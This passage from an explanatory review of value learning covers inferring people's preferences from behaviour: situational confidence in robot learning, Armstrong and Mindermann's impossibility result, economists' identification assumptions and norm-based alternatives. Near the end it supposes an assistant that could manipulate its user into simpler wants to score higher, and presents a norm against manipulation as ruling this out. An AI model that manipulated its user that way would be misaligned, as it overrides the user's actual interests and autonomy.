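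Dennett's example of a borderline case is a thermostat. "Switch on when it's cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of what it does. Ana's "fine, thanks" is easier to classify, because a rule triggered by a greeting predicts it very well. The short programs that ROTE writes are also devices in this sense, so an assistant could compare them with goals in the same way. If a device explains a behaviour better than a goal does, the assistant should learn less about Ana's preferences from that behaviour, but it shouldn't conclude that she has none.

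### When no known goal fits

Sometimes a person is pursuing a goal that the learner has never considered. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a robot that can notice this. The robot infers β together with the goal, whereas most methods fix β in advance. If one of the goals it considers explains the person's movements well, the robot judges that goal likely and infers a high β. If none does, it infers a low β and hardly changes its beliefs about the goal. The researchers call the inferred β "situational confidence".

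Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included three things a person might care about: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and keeping away from a laptop. It considered 19 ways of weighting these and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a preference the model did not include, the robot spread probability over all 19 weightings and favoured the lowest values of β.

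Two other tests went less well. When people started from a different position, some of the paths that avoided their bodies also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, but under the robot's formula the best path went straight down and then along the tabletop. The robot was therefore still uncertain after one demonstration, though it inferred the right goal from all 12 together.

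People can also correct a robot by pushing its arm while it moves. To respond quickly, the robot estimates β from the efficiency of the push. It works out the gentlest push that would have changed the features it knows about in the same way, and compares it with the actual push. Someone who wants the cup lower will push it down. If they push mostly sideways and the cup happens to drop a little, they probably want something else. The robot then adjusts how much it thinks the person cares about a feature:

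new weight = old weight − step size × P(a known goal explains the push) × change in the feature

In a user study, 12 people corrected a robot that used this method and one with a fixed β. Two tasks concerned the cup's height and two its angle. In each pair, the robot's model included the relevant feature for one task but not the other. When the feature was included, the two methods did about equally well. When it was missing, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour (p = 0.001), and people reported less unwanted learning. That robot avoided drawing a false conclusion from the corrections, although it did not learn what people wanted.

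Bobu and colleagues admit two basic limits. A robot with many goals to choose from can often find one that roughly fits a small amount of behaviour, so when the person's actual goal isn't among them, it may mistake the mismatch for slight noise. It needs a lot of varied behaviour to tell the difference. A low β also doesn't show whether the goal is missing or the Boltzmann formula is a poor model of how the person acts.

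Ana's routines pose a different problem because a wrong explanation fits them too well. A liking for the old road perfectly explains five drives on it, and a liking for 21 degrees perfectly explains a thermostat setting that never changes, so situational confidence would be high in both cases. Situational confidence can protect an assistant from misreading behaviour that looks erratic, but behaviour that comes from a habit or a default looks consistent, so the assistant still has to consider habits and defaults separately.

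### A separate reliability for each feature

With a single β, a learner assumes that people are equally careful about everything. Someone carrying a cup of coffee may watch its angle closely and forget about the laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁ × w₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × w₂ × feature₂ + …)

Here w is how much the person cares about a feature, and β is how reliably their demonstrations reflect that. If someone's paths pass the laptop at widely varying distances, they may not care about it (w near zero) or may not have been paying attention (β near zero). The formula contains only the product of w and β, so more such paths won't show which explanation is true.

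The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. It uses simulated people to learn how much a feature varies when a person is paying attention to it and when they aren't. It then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns from these, it gives a high β to the feature it asked about and a low β to the others. For the original demonstrations, it does the reverse.

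In simulations with ten original demonstrations and up to five new ones, this generally worked better than asking about random features. The researchers then tested 12 people with a real robot arm. The robot named the neglected feature, showed people what it would currently do, or just asked for more demonstrations. Naming the feature improved the robot's choice of paths by 0.021, where 1 is the full range between the worst and best paths. The other two conditions made it worse by 0.016 and 0.018.

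Much of the benefit came from the weighting. Without it, the robot's choices got worse by 0.017 even after the robot had named the feature. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the results did not differ significantly between them. Naming the feature still helped by giving the robot a good reason to assume that people had paid attention to it. But the researchers had told everyone that all four features mattered, so the study can't show whether the method recognises a person who really doesn't care about the laptop.

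The method would not help with Ana's thermostat. A setting that never varies looks like something she controls carefully. Comparing her with inattentive people would correct that impression, because their settings wouldn't vary either, but the assistant would still learn nothing about her preference.

### Limited attention and foresight

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* models attention itself. Each simulated driver picks a few objects on the road to think about, weighing how useful they are for planning against the effort of keeping them in mind, and then plans as if nothing else were there. Drivers can also have biases, such as a tendency to overlook ice, and the method infers these biases from their driving.

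The researchers first simulated 1,000 drivers in a simple grid, with 125 drives each. The method recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well. It was less accurate for parked cars, because the consequences of hitting one are so bad that even drivers inclined to ignore parked cars usually pay attention to them. The researchers then simulated 215 drivers in ten scenes from recordings of real traffic. Eighty short drives, or about 12 minutes of driving, were enough to estimate a driver's biases.

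None of these drivers was human, though, and the method was given all their preferences in advance. A value learner would have to jointly infer what people want and what they notice, which the researchers leave to future work.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, do infer a reward function, and from real people. In their data, 52 people crossed a simulated road and 47 others drove on a simulated highway. The model assumes that people want the same things throughout but plan further ahead in some situations than in others:

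P(action given situation) = sum over planning depths of P(depth given situation) × P(action given depth and situation)

This is also a mixture model, with planning depths in place of sources and the situation in place of cues. The researchers tested it on episodes they had not used for training.

| Method | Pedestrians' actions predicted correctly | Drivers' actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
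| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Mix of depths fixed for each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of depths varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct copying, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Allowing for limited foresight clearly improved the predictions, but it is less clear whether it gave a better account of what people wanted. The new rewards were quite similar to those from the standard method, with correlations of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, and the researchers couldn't check them against an independent record of each person's preferences. Direct copying predicted best of all, even though it infers no preferences.

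### When everyone makes mistakes

A learner can also do without a formula for how people choose. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only that each person falls short of the best possible result by no more than a stated allowance:

best possible reward − reward from what the person did ≤ allowance

The learner keeps every reward function that satisfies this condition for everyone it has observed. Observing another person can rule out more reward functions but never brings one back.

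If the assistant allows that Ana's choice of road may lose her up to ten minutes a day, it can conclude from her drives on the old road only that the new road isn't more than ten minutes better for her. It would learn no more from five hundred drives than from five. This is a sensible way to treat a habit, but it leaves the assistant knowing very little.

The algorithm can learn more from several people who make different mistakes, even if none of them does well. In one test, simulated travellers crossed a grid with 20 shortcuts, and each traveller knew only one. The score was how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal according to the inferred rewards, so lower is better. The algorithm scored 0.389 with data from one traveller and 0.043 with data from all 20. A standard method scored 0.564 and 0.550, because it tends to assign high rewards to whatever people do often.

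In another test, five artificial demonstrators could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. The researchers trained a small language model on their attempts and checked how often it rated a correct solution above a nearly correct one. It did so 64 percent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 percent with all five. The standard method averaged 32 percent, worse than guessing.

A reward function that values everything equally also satisfies the condition, so the researchers prefer functions that rate the demonstrators well above a poor baseline, such as random behaviour. Someone has to set the allowance, which may exclude the true reward function if it is too small and excludes almost nothing if it is too large. The demonstrators in these tests had the same goals, whereas Ana's neighbours may take other roads because they like them.

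### When to ask

Asking Ana is sometimes more efficient than collecting more data. Suppose the assistant has to heat her holiday cottage and thinks there is a 54 percent chance that she prefers 21 degrees. If she loses 10 units of utility from a wrong temperature and 1 from being asked a question, choosing 21 without asking has an expected loss of 4.6, so the assistant should ask. At 83 percent the expected loss is 1.7, which still justifies a question if her answer would settle the matter. At 95 percent it is 0.5, less than the loss from a question, so the assistant should not ask.

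Even if people in her position answer correctly only nine times out of ten, a yes raises the probability from 54 to 91 percent. No number of thermostat readings could raise it that far while the assistant thinks she is probably not paying attention.

The wording matters because a question can prompt an automatic polite reply. "Is the temperature all right?" invites another "fine, thanks", whereas "Would you like the cottage at 19 or 21?" gives her two options to compare and no obvious polite answer.

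Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working together with a person should stop and ask when its confidence is low for every goal. If the robot is doing a task by itself near someone, they think it may be appropriate to ignore a correction it can't explain. Ignoring it seems risky, since the person may be pushing the robot's arm away to avoid getting hurt. The robot can stop moving without learning anything from the push.

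Questions take up people's time, and Merker and colleagues found no clear preference for them. Of their 12 participants, five preferred the robot to name the feature, five preferred it to show them its planned movement, and two preferred no guidance. If Ana's assistant asked about every preset in her home, she would probably start agreeing to make the questions stop. It should ask when the possible sources of her behaviour point to different preferences and a lot depends on the answer, as with the heating but not her Monday coffee.

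In the driving example, the most useful question to ask her may be whether she knows that the new road is open. If she didn't know, she will learn it from the question, and her choice the next morning will be better evidence of her preference than all her earlier drives.

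## Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

All the assistant's calculations so far have depended on assumptions that did not come from Ana's log. To use a mixture model, for example, it needed a probability for each source of her behaviour and a rule for how she acts when she does choose. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that such assumptions are necessary however long the log is.

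A person can be modelled as two parts, a reward function and a "planner" that turns the reward function's scores into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two parts produce together, and has to work out both parts from it.

### Three explanations for one loaf

Suppose Ana can buy rye or white bread and always buys rye. At least three combinations of planner and reward function explain this.

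| Planner | Score for rye | Score for white | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: picks the higher score | 1 | 0 | Rye |
| Indifferent: picks rye whatever the scores | 0 | 0 | Rye |
| Contrary: picks the lower score | −1 | 0 | Rye |

In the first row Ana likes rye, in the second she doesn't care, and in the third she prefers white but always buys the loaf she doesn't want. The indifferent planner would fit her purchases equally well with any other scores, so her purchases can't rule out any reward function.

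Watching a person in more situations doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation. Even then, the observer can give a score of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and a perfect planner seeking the highest score will reproduce her behaviour, whatever it is. If each 1 is changed to −1, a planner seeking the lowest score will reproduce it too.

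Allowing for noise makes no difference, because the Boltzmann formula multiplies β by the reward, and reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. Ana buys rye 88 percent of the time if β is 2 and rye is worth one unit more to her than white, and also if β is −2 and rye is worth one unit less. No number of purchases can change the odds between these two hypotheses. The assistant has avoided this problem until now only by assuming β is positive.

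This ambiguity matters when the assistant has to act. Suppose it must buy Ana a loaf, and the one she wants is worth 1 to her and the other 0. If it buys rye, she may lose the whole unit. If it tosses a coin, she will lose half a unit on average whichever loaf she wants, and no other method can guarantee a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

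### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This rule might seem to exclude a contrary planner, which sounds needlessly complicated. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Ana's behaviour has 10,000 lines. No combination of planner and reward function can be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward function would also reproduce her behaviour. The indifferent planner needs those 10,000 lines and a few more that score every outcome 0. The perfect and contrary planners need the same program and a few lines that score whatever it does 1 or −1, respectively. All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation of her behaviour can be.

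A sensible explanation would probably be longer, because it would also have to separate what Ana wants from her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to include the size of every such effect.

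They argue for this last step but do not prove it. Their proof about the three simple explanations also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. But the problem remains even if the sensible explanation is short, because adding a minus sign to both its reward function and its planner produces an explanation of almost the same length, in which Ana wants the opposite of everything she seems to want. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

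### Alice's poker hand

Yet people regularly work out what others want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only four tens can beat her hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may be calling because she wants money and expects to win, or because she is attracted to Bob, expects to lose, and hopes that winning will flatter him.

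Most observers would expect to learn whether Alice wants Bob or money by watching her for longer, for example to see how she responds when Bob flirts with her or what she does if she glimpses his cards. In a later blog post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong argues that this works only because observers already assume a lot about how people behave. In principle, a woman who wanted Bob could act exactly like one who wanted money in every situation, though she would be unlike any human we know.

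Armstrong concludes that learning people's values is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". People largely agree about when someone is angry, or that being drunk impairs judgement. Observation alone can't produce such agreement, so they must share assumptions, which a designer could also give to a value learner. The designer would have to do this only once, even though each person's values would have to be learned separately.

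A commenter on the post objected that these assumptions are no easier to identify than preferences. What people say about each other is also behaviour, so many different sets of assumptions would fit it. The commenter also worried that a learner that adopted people's current opinions about what someone wants would adopt their mistakes too.

Armstrong agreed that the task is no easier, but thought that looking inside the process that produces the behaviour could help. One program for Alice might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if the chance is above half. Another might estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it is below half. Alice calls in this game under either program, but she seems to want money under the first and to want to lose under the second. The equivalent for a brain would be to find a person's mental models of situations and the parts that the person labels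 as better or worse. An observer would still have to assume that these labels express what the person wants, and Armstrong admitted that the neuroscience was mostly science fiction for now.

Designers are people, so they already share many of the assumptions that link behaviour to preferences. They can write down now the ones they are confident about, such as that people don't generally try to get what they dislike. Assumptions about cases on which people disagree will be harder to write down.

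### Could infants' cues supply the assumptions?

The cues infants use are promising candidates because people share them from an early age. The efficiency principle, for instance, can rule out a contrary planner. Suppose two stalls sell the same loaf, and Ana goes to the nearer one 88 percent of the time. If the assistant assumes that the extra walk makes the farther stall worth one unit less to her, β must be 2. With β at −2, she would go to the farther stall 88 percent of the time. She buys rye 88 percent of the time, so with β at 2 the assistant can infer that rye is worth one unit more to her than white.

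An assumption about walking therefore helped the assistant infer which bread she likes. But the assistant also had to assume that she chooses loaves the same way she chooses stalls, since someone could in theory walk efficiently but pick bread she dislikes. The naive utility calculus includes this assumption because it models a person as a single agent who weighs rewards against costs.

Even three-month-olds seem to expect efficient reaching, though they may have learned some of this by watching other people.

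A harder problem is that these cues help babies predict behaviour, which is a different task from finding out what is good for someone. All three explanations of Ana's bread predict the same purchases, so a baby that predicts them correctly has no evidence that it has attributed the right wants to her. Looking-time tests can't show this either, because they measure only what babies expect to happen next. The difference also matters when Ana takes the old road out of habit. An observer who thinks she loves the road will predict her drives correctly but give her bad advice.

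The best reply is that people also use their understanding of others to help them, which tests that understanding further. If a child hands Ana the wrong loaf, she will probably say so. Her protest is more behaviour to interpret, since a thoroughly contrary person would protest when given what she wanted. Helping therefore still requires an assumption, but a very plausible one, that people complain more about what they don't want than about what they want. Politeness weakens this evidence, since Ana may say "thanks" even for a loaf she dislikes.

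Even if the assistant uses all the infants' cues, it will still face questions on which adults disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In other research, people disagreed about which gamble it was rational to choose, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The cues can rule out that Ana hates everything she buys, but they can't show how much of her late-night viewing is a mistake.

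*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a richer assumption called resource rationality, which is that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. Under this assumption, many apparent errors are reasonable shortcuts, such as habits that save the effort of planning. A learner that assumes this can allow for mistakes while giving more weight to decisions a person thought about for longer. It can also dismiss the contrary planner, because putting scarce effort into getting the wrong loaf makes no sense.

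This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that some such assumption is necessary. But they doubted a related proposal, which treats biases as sensible responses to the environments in which humans evolved. They thought it would be extremely difficult to work out in practice, and pointed out that people don't want what evolution favours.

### What economists have to assume

Economists have worked out which assumptions allow them to infer preferences from choices. Rawat and Rust explain that the unknowns are the person's rewards, their beliefs about what each action will lead to, and how much they care about the future. For someone who faces ten situations with two possible actions in each, their formula gives 211 unknown numbers, but an observer who knew exactly how often the person took each action in each situation would have only ten numbers to infer them from.

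Economists usually fill the gap with three assumptions. They assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which the economists can estimate from data. They often assume a particular figure for how much people discount the future. Finally, they assume that they know the reward for one action in each situation, called the anchor action, and they use it to calculate the rewards for the other actions. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, for instance, the researchers set the reward for giving up on the story at zero. The assumption about how much the walk mattered to Ana played a similar part in the example with the two stalls.

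If the anchor is wrong, the other rewards will be wrong too, even though the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. A video service might reasonably assume that turning off the television is worth zero to Ana. But if she has to get up to find the remote control, she may keep watching a programme she doesn't enjoy, and the service will infer that she likes it.

A perfect fit is therefore poor evidence that a learner has found the right rewards. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always get a perfect fit by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Like the perfect planner in the table, this method treats whatever people do as what they want. Such rewards can fail badly when circumstances change.

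Rawat and Rust also report a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify their rewards, apart from a constant that affects all of them equally. The proof assumes a particular kind of planner, so it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. If Ana chooses according to the Boltzmann formula with a positive β, observing her before and after roadworks can show how much she values each road, but it can't show that she follows that formula.

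An observer who knows a person's rewards can infer their beliefs instead. Researchers studying professional tennis assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. With some further assumptions, they could infer what servers believed about how serve direction affected their chances. For most of Ana's week, the assistant knows neither her rewards nor her beliefs. Rawat and Rust say that relatively little work has adapted these methods to people who behave suboptimally, or tried to distinguish an inability to optimise from false beliefs.

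A value learner may not need to identify every reward, though. Rawat and Rust cite research showing that some predictions about new circumstances are the same for every reward function that fits the data. The learner can rely on those predictions without knowing which reward function is right, if its other assumptions hold.

### Predicting choices in a new situation

An observer can know what someone wants and still fail to predict what they will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an observer who tries to predict what an AI system will do in an unfamiliar environment. They assume that the system always picks the action it thinks best, and that the observer can see how well it scores on its goal.

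In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and knows how well each works for its usual patients. Doctors then consider using it for patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by another drug. One theory of how the treatments work implies that the first will help 20 percent of these patients and the second 80 percent. Another theory implies 80 percent for the first and 40 percent for the second. Both theories fit everything an observer has seen, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

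The same problem can arise with people. Ana may think the bread is good because of the baker or because of the old stone oven, and either belief would explain her Saturday walks. If the baker moves to another shop and leaves the oven behind, the assistant can't tell from those walks which shop she will choose.

Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer knows that something has changed but not how, past behaviour can't rule out any decision. If the observer also can't see the goal, and has no information about how it relates to anything measurable, behaviour doesn't narrow down what the system will prefer in the new environment.

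These are worst-case results, because they allow for every theory that fits the data. Observing the system in several environments and making assumptions about what causes what both narrow the possibilities. The assistant can also ask Ana why she likes the bread, if it assumes that she knows and will answer honestly.

### Two prices for a mug

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, question whether a person always has a preference to find. They criticise preference purification, in which economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with better reasoning.

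One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between receiving a mug and receiving various amounts of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Other students first received a mug and then said at which prices they would sell it, and their median valuation was $7.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or the money, so it is hard to see a good reason for the difference. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Nobody had misunderstood the options, so Bernheim and Rangel's exclusion of mistaken choices doesn't help to decide between the two valuations.

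In another experiment, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungrier. Again, the inconsistency doesn't show which choice was the mistake.

Infante and colleagues argue that preference purification assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, with consistent preferences that the person's psychology distorts. They find no psychological theory of this inner agent in the economists' work. If there is no such agent, removing the distortions may not leave a preference behind.

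Some mistakes are uncontroversial. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who pays more for the same amount has made a mistake. A wrong click that Ana corrects at once is also clearly a mistake.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends preference purification by arguing that purified preferences can be the ones a person would have if their attitudes were consistent, which doesn't require an inner agent. This answers the psychological objection, but consistency alone can't settle how much a person values the mug, because someone who always values it at $3 is as consistent as someone who always values it at $7.

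When some of a person's choices conflict, an assistant can still rely on the ones that don't, as Bernheim and Rangel propose. Suppose Ana values a mug at $3.12 when choosing between it and money, but at $7.12 when selling it. Either way, she would rather have the mug than $2, and would rather have $9 than the mug. At $5, she would take the money in the first case but keep the mug in the second, so the assistant has no preference to act on and needs some other guide.

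### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that some values are hard to compare. For example, a person may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option, yet not be indifferent between them. A single score for each outcome can't represent this.

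They therefore think an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as the standards for a good assistant, and that everyone affected should help negotiate those norms. They accept that learning rewards is reasonable for narrow tasks in which people readily weigh one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Most of Ana's week consists of tasks like these.

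Norms would be particularly useful when an assistant can influence the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. Suppose Ana's assistant can achieve an outcome worth 6 by her present wants. It could also manipulate her into behaving as if she had much simpler wants, then achieve an outcome worth 10 by those wants but only 5 by her present ones. If it assigns a probability above 20 percent to her new behaviour expressing what she really wants, manipulating her has the higher expected value. A norm against manipulation would rule this out whatever probability the assistant assigned.

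One objection is that norms also need interpretation, and people disagree about them at least as much as they disagree about bread. A good assistant also has to know what its user wants, so it still has to infer some preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that people can write norms down and argue about them in public, which is harder with a reward function a machine has inferred from someone's shopping.

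An assistant can also use a norm to decide what to do when a person's choices conflict, as Ana's do about late-night television. For example, people could agree that a video service should keep to any limit she sets in advance, even if they disagree about which choice shows what she really wants.
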